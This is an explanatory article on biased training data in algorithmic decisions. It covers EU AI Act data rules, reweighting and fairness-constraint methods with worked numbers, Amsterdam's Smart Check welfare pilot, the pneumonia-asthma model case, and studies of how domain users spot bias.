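The laws have not changed. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as prohibiting disparate impact, and the bureau's new rule does not settle whether it does. Borrowers and job applicants can still sue, and applicants' disparate-impact claims against Workday are going ahead. But if examinations mattered more to lenders than lawsuits did, lenders now have less reason to collect demographic data or look for fairer models. The interviews took place before these changes, so they do not show how many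 lenders have cut back.

### What EU law requires, and when

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also state what they assume the data measure, examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect and reduce those biases.

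These requirements address several of the problems above. For example, a developer who used medical costs as a label for medical need would have to write that assumption down. But the article gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" and doesn't specify which of the competing standards for an unbiased dataset applies.

Article 10 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it shortly before that date. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into other products. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

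EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity and health but not sex or age. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a, which extends it to the developers and users of all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

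The European Commission proposed letting developers use sensitive data to correct bias whenever this was "necessary". The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 and recommended keeping the stricter test, "strictly necessary". Parliament and the Council kept it, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* shows. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions. Developers may use sensitive data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must secure the data, limit its reuse and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

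In December 2026, a European bank that meets these conditions may collect data on ethnicity to test its loan model for bias, but Article 10 does not yet require it to look for bias. The permission also does not require applicants to answer. The bank must later delete the data, which protects applicants' privacy but makes later checks harder. If the bank retrains its model on new loans and a feedback loop brings the bias back, it may have to ask a new group of applicants about their ethnicity to detect it.

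## Correcting biased data by computation

Developers who cannot collect better data can try to repair the data they have. They can change how much each training case counts, or constrain training so that the model's results don't differ too much between groups. Neither method adds information about people, so both depend on an assumption about what is wrong with the records. Developers also need to know each person's group to make the repair, even if the finished model never uses that information.

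### Reweighting the training cases

Reweighting means counting some training cases more and others less, so that groups are balanced during training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, imagine an employment bureau whose records show that companies systematically favoured white men for senior posts. The bureau wants a model that learns what else the companies look for. The paper gives each case from group g with label y the weight

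w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Here P(g) is the share of cases from group g, P(y) is the share with label y, and P(g, y) is the share with both. The numerator is the share of cases that would have both if labels were unrelated to group membership, and the denominator is the share that actually do.

Suppose the bureau has records of 60 people from group A, 40 of them with a positive label, and 40 people from group B, 10 of them with a positive label.

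| Group and label | Cases | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 40 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| A, negative | 20 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| B, positive | 10 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| B, negative | 30 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 20 |

Weighting changes the share of positive labels from 67% to 50% in group A and from 25% to 50% in group B. The overall share stays at 50%, which matters to a bank or university that can accept only a fixed number of applicants.

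The weights change the scores a model learns. If 15 people in group B have a degree and 5 of them have a positive label, the unweighted score for group B members with a degree is 0.33. With the weights, the 5 positives count as 10 and the 10 negatives as 6.7, so the score rises to 0.60. This assumes the model can tell the groups apart. If it cannot, the weights affect the scores of everyone with a degree, in both groups.

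Kamiran and Calders also describe a more intrusive method, "massaging", which changes labels. In the example, it would change 10 of group B's labels from negative to positive and 10 of group A's from positive to negative, starting with the cases a preliminary model classifies with the least confidence. A third method, for algorithms that cannot use weights, duplicates some cases and deletes others. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes reweighting, which leaves every label unchanged.

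In tests on the Adult income data, an ordinary decision tree predicted a high income 16.5 percentage points more often for men than for women. Removing sex from the features left the gap almost unchanged, at 16.7 points. Resampling the data by duplicating and deleting borderline cases reduced the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighting kept accuracy high, but generally gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap than massaging or this kind of resampling.

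The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because the tests measured accuracy against the original labels, which may reflect prejudice. Kamiran and Calders accept that it is debatable whether to insist on accuracy in that case.

The formula always equalizes the groups' shares of positive labels, whatever caused the difference between them. In the town where 90 of 100 borrowers in group A and 70 of 100 in group B repaid, it would make both groups' weighted repayment rate 80%. The bank may want this if employers or raters caused the difference. But the bank breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%, so if group B's true rate is still 70%, it would lose an average of €500 on each loan to group B.

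### How a learner comes to reject a whole group

Testing which repairs undo which kinds of damage requires a case where the truth is known. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, construct one mathematically. They start with two groups and the best possible rule based on the available features. This rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong about the same share of each. They call this error rate the noise. They then damage the data on group B, the disadvantaged group. Some of its positive cases go missing, and raters mislabel some of the remaining positive cases as negative.

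Suppose each group has 180 people, and the best possible rule accepts half of each group but is wrong a third of the time because of noise. In group B, 60 of the 90 people the rule accepts are truly positive, as are 30 of the 90 it rejects. Now suppose the training data includes only a third of group B's positives.

| Group B | True positives in the population | Positives in the data | Negatives in the data |
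|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule accepts | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Best rule rejects | 30 | 10 | 60 |

Negatives now outnumber positives in both rows. On these data the best rule makes 40 errors (30 + 10), while rejecting everyone in group B produces only 30. A learning algorithm that minimises errors will therefore reject the whole group, including the 60 good candidates the best rule would have accepted.

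This would not happen without noise, because everyone in the top row would be positive and the algorithm would still accept them no matter how many were missing.

Reweighting solves the problem in this example. With group A's undamaged data included, Kamiran and Calders' formula gives group B's positives a weight of 1.6 and its negatives a weight of 0.8. After weighting, the top row has 32 positives and 24 negatives, and the bottom row has 16 and 48, so the algorithm accepts the correct half of the group again. Blum and Stangl prove that a similar scheme, which increases only the weight of group B's positives, works if cases are missing or if labels are wrong.

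Reweighting can fail if a group's negative examples go missing and raters also mislabel some of its positives. In one of the paper's examples, there is no noise and a quarter of each group is positive, so a group B of 80 people has 20 positives and 60 negatives. Two-thirds of the negatives go missing, which leaves 20, and raters mislabel half of the positives. The data then contain 40 people from group B, 10 of them labelled positive. That is 25%, the same as in group A, so every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. But half of the 20 people who deserve acceptance now have negative labels. If the raters mislabel one more, the algorithm will reject all 20.

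### A fairness constraint as a repair

Blum and Stangl's main result is that an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best rule even from data with both kinds of damage. Under this constraint, the algorithm considers only models with the same true positive rate in both groups and picks the one with the fewest errors on the damaged data.

In the first example, the best rule finds 60 of group A's 90 positives and 20 of the 30 remaining positives in group B. Both true positive rates are 67%, because removing positives at random doesn't change the rate. The best rule therefore satisfies the constraint. A model that rejects everyone in group B has a true positive rate of zero there, so to satisfy the constraint it would also have to reject everyone in group A.

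| Model | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule in both groups | 60 | 40 | 100 | Yes |
| Best rule in A, reject everyone in B | 60 | 30 | 90 | No |
| Reject everyone | 90 | 30 | 120 | Yes |

Here, a fairness constraint makes the model more accurate on the people it will be used to judge, contrary to the common assumption that such constraints reduce accuracy. The constraint does lower accuracy on the biased data.

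The theorem holds under two conditions:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

In these formulas, r is group B's share of the population, η is the noise, β₊ and β₋ are the shares of group B's positives and negatives that remain in the data, and ν is the share of the remaining positives that raters mislabel. If the first condition fails, rejecting everyone in both groups produces fewer errors on the damaged data than the best rule does. If group A had only 36 people in the example, rejecting everyone would produce 48 errors and the best rule 52, so the constraint would harm group A too instead of repairing the harm to group B. If the second condition fails, accepting everyone produces fewer errors than the best rule. Both conditions hold for any amount of damage if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the noise is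 below one third.

Equalised odds is a stricter constraint that also requires equal false positive rates. It works when positives are missing from the data but not when they are mislabelled as negatives, because each mislabelled person in group B whom the best rule accepts then counts as a false positive.

The result depends on several further assumptions:

- The groups have equal base rates.
- The best rule has the same error rate in both groups, and its errors are spread evenly among the people it accepts and rejects.
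- Within group B, every positive case is equally likely to go missing, and every remaining one is equally likely to be mislabelled.
- There is enough data to rule out chance effects.
- The model can use group membership or infer it from other features.

If the base rates differ, the constraint can exclude the best rule. Suppose the rule should accept only 45 of the 180 people in group B, with the same noise. It would accept 30 of the group's 75 positives, or 40%, compared with 67% in group A. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The assumption of equal base rates is a version of "we're all equal", and nobody can check it in the damaged data.

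The assumption that cases go missing at random is just as important. In the earlier lending example, the cases were not missing at random, and a bank that equalised the recorded true positive rates harmed the group it meant to help. An equal opportunity constraint can therefore repair the damage or add to it, depending on how the cases went missing.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax some of these assumptions. They prove that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting. The noise may also vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half and the base rates remain equal. A similar result holds for arbitrary data if the benchmark is a model that can leave uncertain cases unclassified and satisfies equal opportunity on the rest. The constrained model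 then matches the benchmark on every case the benchmark classifies.

They also consider data that is damaged again each time developers collect it, as in a feedback loop, and derive a limit on how many rounds the constraint can withstand. They concede that such simple models of bias cannot represent historical and social biases accurately.

In 2020, before Amsterdam tried correcting bias by computation on welfare applicants, a researcher named Goedhart compared several fairness methods at the city. Goedhart concluded that they "don't always deliver on their promises", according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* by CBS, the Dutch statistics office. The trade-off between fairness and predictive power, Goedhart found, depended mainly on the quality of the original data.

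### Why Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, its model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, in 2019. That year, the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city wanted to show it could do better, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

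In the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's initial screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors among a larger share of those it investigated. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

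The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each feature adds to a score. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out protected attributes and also postcodes, which could have revealed ethnicity.

The training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations. They covered only people someone had already chosen to investigate, so over 50% of the cases had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

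The data may therefore have had both kinds of damage Blum and Stangl describe, missing cases and wrong labels. Reweighting can fail when both are present.

### The first model and the reweighting

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city judged the model by its false positive share, perhaps partly because it could calculate this by checking only the flagged applications. Calculating a false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged applicants were blameless.

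The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The error rates that Lighthouse Reports published imply that, according to the labels, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in the test merited investigation. The model flagged 59% of these cases among non-Dutch applicants and 44% among Dutch ones.

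The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

The developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the model. They reweighted the training data by nationality, in the direction that Kamiran and Calders' formula would give. Cases worth investigating counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if they had a Western one. The developers weighted the other cases the opposite way. They did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

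On the test applications, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as one might expect when base rates differ, and full-time parents fared worse relative to other applicants than they had before. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. On the *Researchworthiness* page of the Algorithm Register, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

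Equal false positive shares do not show which group's treatment changed. In the first test, the shares for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were 4 percentage points apart. A city could close that gap by sparing 4 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants a needless investigation, or by needlessly investigating 4 more in every 100 Dutch applicants. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, calls this kind of approach "naïve optimization". She says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that there are "a billion ways" to equalise a number, and that many may not serve the purpose of equalising it.

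### Objections before the pilot

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. They responded to its criticism by using fewer features and leaving out age, but the council withdrew from the project after six months and two more meetings.

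In a March 2022 letter, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. The council also called the algorithm disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This argument has some force, since a model that found all 30 fraudulent applications among 1,000 and wrongly flagged only 10% of the rest would still flag 97 honest applicants. However, Smart Check screened for significant errors of any kind, which are presumably more common than fraud.

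Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients with their cases, feared that officials could use the system to avoid responsibility, which would make its mistakes harder to correct. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the project because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That may explain some of the members' distrust, but it does not address their objection about proportionality.

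Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, criticised the reweighting itself. Balancing the data by nationality, he argued, would not guarantee fairness to women with a migration background, and correcting that would not guarantee fairness to migrant women in particular postcodes. Suppose the city has 100 applicants in each of four groups, with these numbers wrongly flagged:

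| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 20 | 10 | 15% |
| Non-Dutch | 10 | 20 | 15% |
| Both | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The model shows no gap when tested by nationality alone or by sex alone, but it wrongly flags twice as many non-Dutch women as non-Dutch men. De Zwart's deeper objection was that a city should not use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. No change to the weights could resolve this objection. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not claim it.

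### The pilot and the reversed bias

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model to screen nearly 1,600 new applications in a pilot. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Staff checked each flagged application before a full investigation began, but these investigations now had consequences.

The model flagged more people than the city had hoped and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The direction of the bias had also changed:

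| Who or what did the screening | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, applications from 2021–22 | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, applications from 2021–22 | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women |

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged in the pilot. The same model had wrongly flagged more men in the earlier applications, and the developers had not reweighted the data by sex, so an excessive correction cannot be the whole explanation.

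### What might explain the reversal

A badly chosen threshold probably explains why the model flagged so many people. If half of the training cases were positive, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. If only 7% of the pilot's applicants merited investigation and the two populations were otherwise the same, the corrected odds are 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.10, which is a probability of 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of meriting investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The 7% is only a rough guide because it is the share of applicants that caseworkers flagged, not the share who merited investigation.

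Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix but does not think it explains the reversed bias. A threshold that is too low wrongly flags more people in every group. It could reverse a gap only if the groups' scores were distributed differently, for example if many blameless Dutch applicants scored just above 0.56 and the flagged blameless non-Dutch applicants scored much higher.

The population could also have changed, but a fall in the share of applicants who merit investigation would not reverse the gap by itself. Suppose the reweighted model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group in the earlier applications, where 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants were blameless. It would then have flagged 28% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of the blameless non-Dutch ones. If 93% of both groups in the pilot were blameless and the model flagged them at the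 same rates, it would wrongly flag 26% of all Dutch applicants and 35% of all non-Dutch applicants, which is the opposite of the gap seen in the pilot.

Applicants' features would also need to have changed. The model was not given anyone's nationality, so reweighting could affect scores only by changing how much features such as assets or addresses added to them. If more of the blameless Dutch applicants in 2023 had features that the reweighted model associated with errors, it would have wrongly flagged more of them. This is plausible, since the pilot took place more than a year after the earlier applications, but the published results do not show whether it happened.

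Subjective labels are a third possible explanation, because staff also decided which flags were wrong. Suppose the model flags ten blameless people from each group, and staff wrongly uphold the flags on one Dutch applicant and four non-Dutch applicants. The records will show nine false positives for Dutch applicants and six for non-Dutch applicants, although the model made ten mistakes in each group. This bias could explain why Dutch applicants seemed worse off under both the caseworkers and the pilot. It does not explain why the first model showed the opposite pattern, unless that model was biased enough against non-Dutch applicants to outweigh the bias in the labels. It also does not explain the change after reweighting, unless staff judged differently once their decisions had consequences.

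Small numbers may partly explain the result. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men (15%) and 146 of the women, or 22% more. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.6, so chance alone could have produced it. If the model wrongly flagged a larger share of people, the same 22% gap would be harder to attribute to chance. The city also checked several characteristics, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance. The developers had kept a correction that looked good on the 2021–22 applications, so some of its success may have been luck that would not recur in new data.

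The threshold therefore seems to explain the number of investigations. The most likely reason for the reversal is perhaps a change in the applicants, combined with chance. The city could have learned more by also scoring the pilot's applications with the original model. If that model had wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants and women too, the reweighting would not have caused the reversal.

### Limits of the journalists' audit

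European data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists the records of individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have supplied wrong or invented numbers, but it saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

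It was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. Officials could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some of their figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall findings were the same.

The totals cover eight characteristics, such as sex, Dutch citizenship and full-time parenthood, but only one at a time, so no one can use them to check whether de Zwart was right about migrant women. Each total also depends on the threshold the city used, so outsiders cannot calculate how the groups would have fared under a higher one.

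### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model, but they could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

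Stopping the pilot protected applicants from a model that had shown no clear benefit. It also returned the decision to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center that many of de Zwart's concerns also apply to the caseworkers' process. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

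## How domain users find bias that developers miss

Developers who use algorithms to correct data have to assume something about what is wrong with it. Often a domain user already knows. Domain users are people who work with the decisions in their field, such as clinicians, caseworkers or recruiters, and they need not know any machine learning. They may know things that a dataset barely shows, such as how staff make the records, which values are implausible, who never reaches the service, and what past staff did informally.

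Researchers studying child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had already analysed the county's records when its staff told them that they had used the wrong files and that the number identifying each child was sometimes wrong (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). With the right files, the dataset shrank from 51,750 children's records to 35,697. In the first analysis, the share of children whose cases the county investigated had risen by about 10 percentage points after it introduced a scoring tool, but this rise disappeared in the second analysis.

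Staff may also know who is missing from the data. In a Colorado county studied in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), three-quarters of child-protection reports came from people legally required to report suspected abuse, such as teachers, police officers and doctors. A caseworker could point out that the records probably miss children whom these people rarely see.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

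The best-known example of informal practice distorting a model comes from a US project in the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. Another program in the project learned readable if-then rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

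Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The labels correctly recorded who died, but for asthma patients they showed outcomes under intensive care, and a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know what would happen without it.

Suppose 10% of all pneumonia patients die. Of 100 who also have asthma, 6 die when treated in intensive care, but 20 would die if the hospital sent them home. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 6% risk of death for the next asthma patient, below the 10% average, so the hospital sends that patient home. Neither more records nor a test on held-back cases would reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in them also received intensive care.

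The project rejected the neural networks. Its researchers knew several ways to correct them for asthma, but worried about what else the networks had learned. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project chose a logistic regression model instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

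Caruana and colleagues do not say who first noticed the asthma rule. Any doctor would probably have found it strange, but doctors could see it only because the model was readable.

### Reading and editing a model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients. They used a newer kind of model that gives each feature its own score and adds the scores up, along with scores for a few pairs of features:

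total = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The software graphs each f, so a doctor can see how the predicted risk changes with age or blood pressure. Suppose a patient's total is −2.2 without the asthma term, which means a 10% risk. If asthma contributes −0.5, the total falls to −2.7 and the risk to 6%. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk can set its contribution to zero, which restores the 10%, or to +0.8, which raises the risk to 20%. But the doctor has to base the +0.8 on medical knowledge, because the records contain too little information about how asthma patients fare without intensive care.

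A model retrained without asthma in its data could still partly learn the pattern from wheezing, which is another feature, much as the bank's model inferred group membership from postcodes. Editing the finished model also avoids this problem.

Making the model readable reduced its accuracy only a little on this dataset. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The original neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02.

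In the graphs, a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients got care sooner. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the program from the 1990s had learned no rule about chest pain, so nobody had suspected that problem. A readable model can therefore miss a pattern that a more accurate model has learned.

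In the heart rate graph, 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered 0 for every normal heart rate. A developer who did not know this might have treated the zeros as missing data and discarded most of the healthy readings.

Predicted risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) warns that jumps at round numbers almost always reflect human behaviour or policy. The 2015 paper suggests that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though the jump at 86 could also be an artefact of the model.

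As Caruana notes, the unedited pneumonia model still suits a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually get. A hospital has to correct the model before using it to choose treatment.

A readable model still leaves a lot for people to check. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms, so they suggest showing doctors only the most important ones for each patient. Amsterdam's Smart Check was also readable, but its developers could not tell from reading it how many people in each group it would wrongly flag.

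### Tools for inspecting data

Software can help people look for such problems in the data as well as in the model. Most of these tools are for machine-learning experts, according to Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*. The main kinds of display are these:

- Summaries of the training data show how often each value occurs. A chart of heart rates would have revealed the gap between 40 and 120 before anyone trained a model.
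- Performance by group shows error rates or selection rates side by side. FairVis, a research tool, does this for combinations of attributes, such as sex and race together.
- Similar cases side by side let a recruiter see two applicants with nearly the same record and different results, then look for the reason.
- Causal diagrams connect features with lines or arrows to show which ones may influence others. A recruiter could use one to trace a gap between men and women back to career breaks.

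Similar-case comparisons and causal diagrams can mislead users. Software can measure similarity only from the records. If staff listed women's skills less fully than men's, a skilled woman's closest matches will be less skilled men, and her treatment will look consistent with theirs. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues explored interface designs with child-welfare workers in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, and the title suggests that workers may also doubt whether similar cases are relevant. In causal diagrams, the software often draws a line wherever two features are correlated, but correlation does not show that one causes the other.

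Nakao and colleagues built a prototype for people with no background in lending or machine learning. They designed it in workshops with 12 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, then tested it online with 388 others. Users could see why a model approved or rejected a loan and change the weight of a feature they thought unfair, though being able to use the tool does not guarantee that they understood it.

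### FairAware

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this understanding in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They built FairAware, a dashboard for checking an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They designed it with a company of more than 15,000 employees, through regular meetings and sessions with inclusion experts, human resources staff, a job seeker and the company's innovation board.

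The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and 34 vacancies, so they knew which biases the data contained. Each vacancy required 10 to 12 skills from a list of 18, and the algorithm calculated the share of those skills each candidate had. Based on what HR staff told them, the researchers gave women two fewer skills on average and a higher chance of a gap in employment. They also gave candidates aged 54 or over two fewer skills, and made higher education less likely for people who did not speak the local language. If the missing skills are random, having two fewer lowers a candidate's match with any vacancy by an average of 2/18, or about 11 percentage points.

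The dashboard displays four measures. In the table's example, which has equal numbers of men and women, the algorithm suggests a vacancy to 40% of the men and 30% of the women.

| Name in FairAware | What it measures | Example for women |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance (statistical parity) | The group's rate minus the average rate | 30% − 35% = −5 points |
| Impact ratio | The group's rate divided by that of the most favoured group | 30% / 40% = 0.75 |
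| Consistency | The share of a candidate's closest matches who got the same result | 4 of 5 matches = 0.8 |
| What-if fairness | The share of candidates whose result would change if their recorded sex changed | 3 of 100 = 3% |

FairAware combines these into an overall score for each group, using weights the user can change. Its home page lists the three groups with the worst scores. Other pages explain the measures, chart the data and show a diagram of how the attributes are related.

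The researchers recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers online for sessions of about 70 minutes. After a tutorial, participants took a test of how well they understood the dashboard. They then had three tasks: choosing an attribute and naming its most disadvantaged group, setting the weights, and looking for the cause of a bias. Afterwards they took the test again.

In the first task, 42 of the 70 participants (60%) named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women". The other 14 were wrong, though only four of them named a different group. Participants who spent longer on the task did better. According to the paper, time spent was the only significant predictor of success, although the successful participants were also younger.

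The median test score rose from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% after them, a difference of less than half a point on a 12.5-point test. Some of the increase may come from practice, since participants answered the same questions twice and the study had no comparison group.

Participants who were more familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard better (a correlation of 0.51), but familiarity was only weakly related to their test scores (0.20, not statistically significant). Only ten participants used the relationship diagram to look for the cause of a bias, the task it was designed for. Seven participants called it the most helpful page, but only two of them had used it for that task.

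### Spotting a bias without understanding the measure

The test scores did not predict who would find the disadvantaged group. This is less surprising given that the home page already shows which groups score worst. The study did not test whether people would have done as well with a simple table of suggestion rates.

A recruiter who can't define statistical parity can still help developers by reporting that women get fewer suggestions. Tupakula and Shamsuddin (2025), in *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment*, went further and showed students and colleagues unlabeled plots of red and blue dots. Participants were more likely to report a difference when the pattern was more lopsided, but the wording of the question also affected their answers. Such plots can prompt someone to investigate a gap, but they cannot explain what caused it.

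Choosing a remedy requires knowing what caused the bias. In FairAware's data, women have fewer skills on record. In a real company, staff might have failed to record some of the women's skills, and the remedy would be to correct the records. Or the women might have had fewer chances to learn, which would be historical bias, with no errors to correct. The four measures do not distinguish between these cases.

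Fairness measures can also conflict. An algorithm that considers only skills produces the same output when someone changes only a candidate's recorded sex. It therefore gets a perfect score on what-if fairness, even though it suggests fewer vacancies to women. A user who gave this measure most of the weight would raise women's overall score, and women might no longer appear among the three worst-off groups.

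Even experts can get fairness measures backwards. Verheyden and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a group discussion misled by people who think a high impact ratio means that an algorithm is fair "when it actually indicates the opposite". But by the paper's own definition, a high ratio is good and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Verheyden and colleagues recommend adding short comprehension questions to such tools and holding several sessions before relying on people's judgements. This seems sensible, though nobody has yet shown that it works. The study also provides little evidence about the value of knowing a field. Because the candidates were invented, no HR employee could remember how a colleague had filled in a form or why a group had stopped applying.

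### When child-welfare workers overrode the score

Some evidence about people with real knowledge of a field comes from Allegheny County's child-protection hotline. Since August 2016, the workers who screen calls there have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a tool calculates from administrative records about the family. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

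For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with recalculated ones. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with about 30% of the others. The workers' decisions seemed to be right, since the agency later offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases that they investigated, compared with 15% of the others.

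Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. When a score was high enough that they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate, they investigated 66% of cases overall, but only 57% of those whose scores should have been below that threshold. At lower scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount overestimates.

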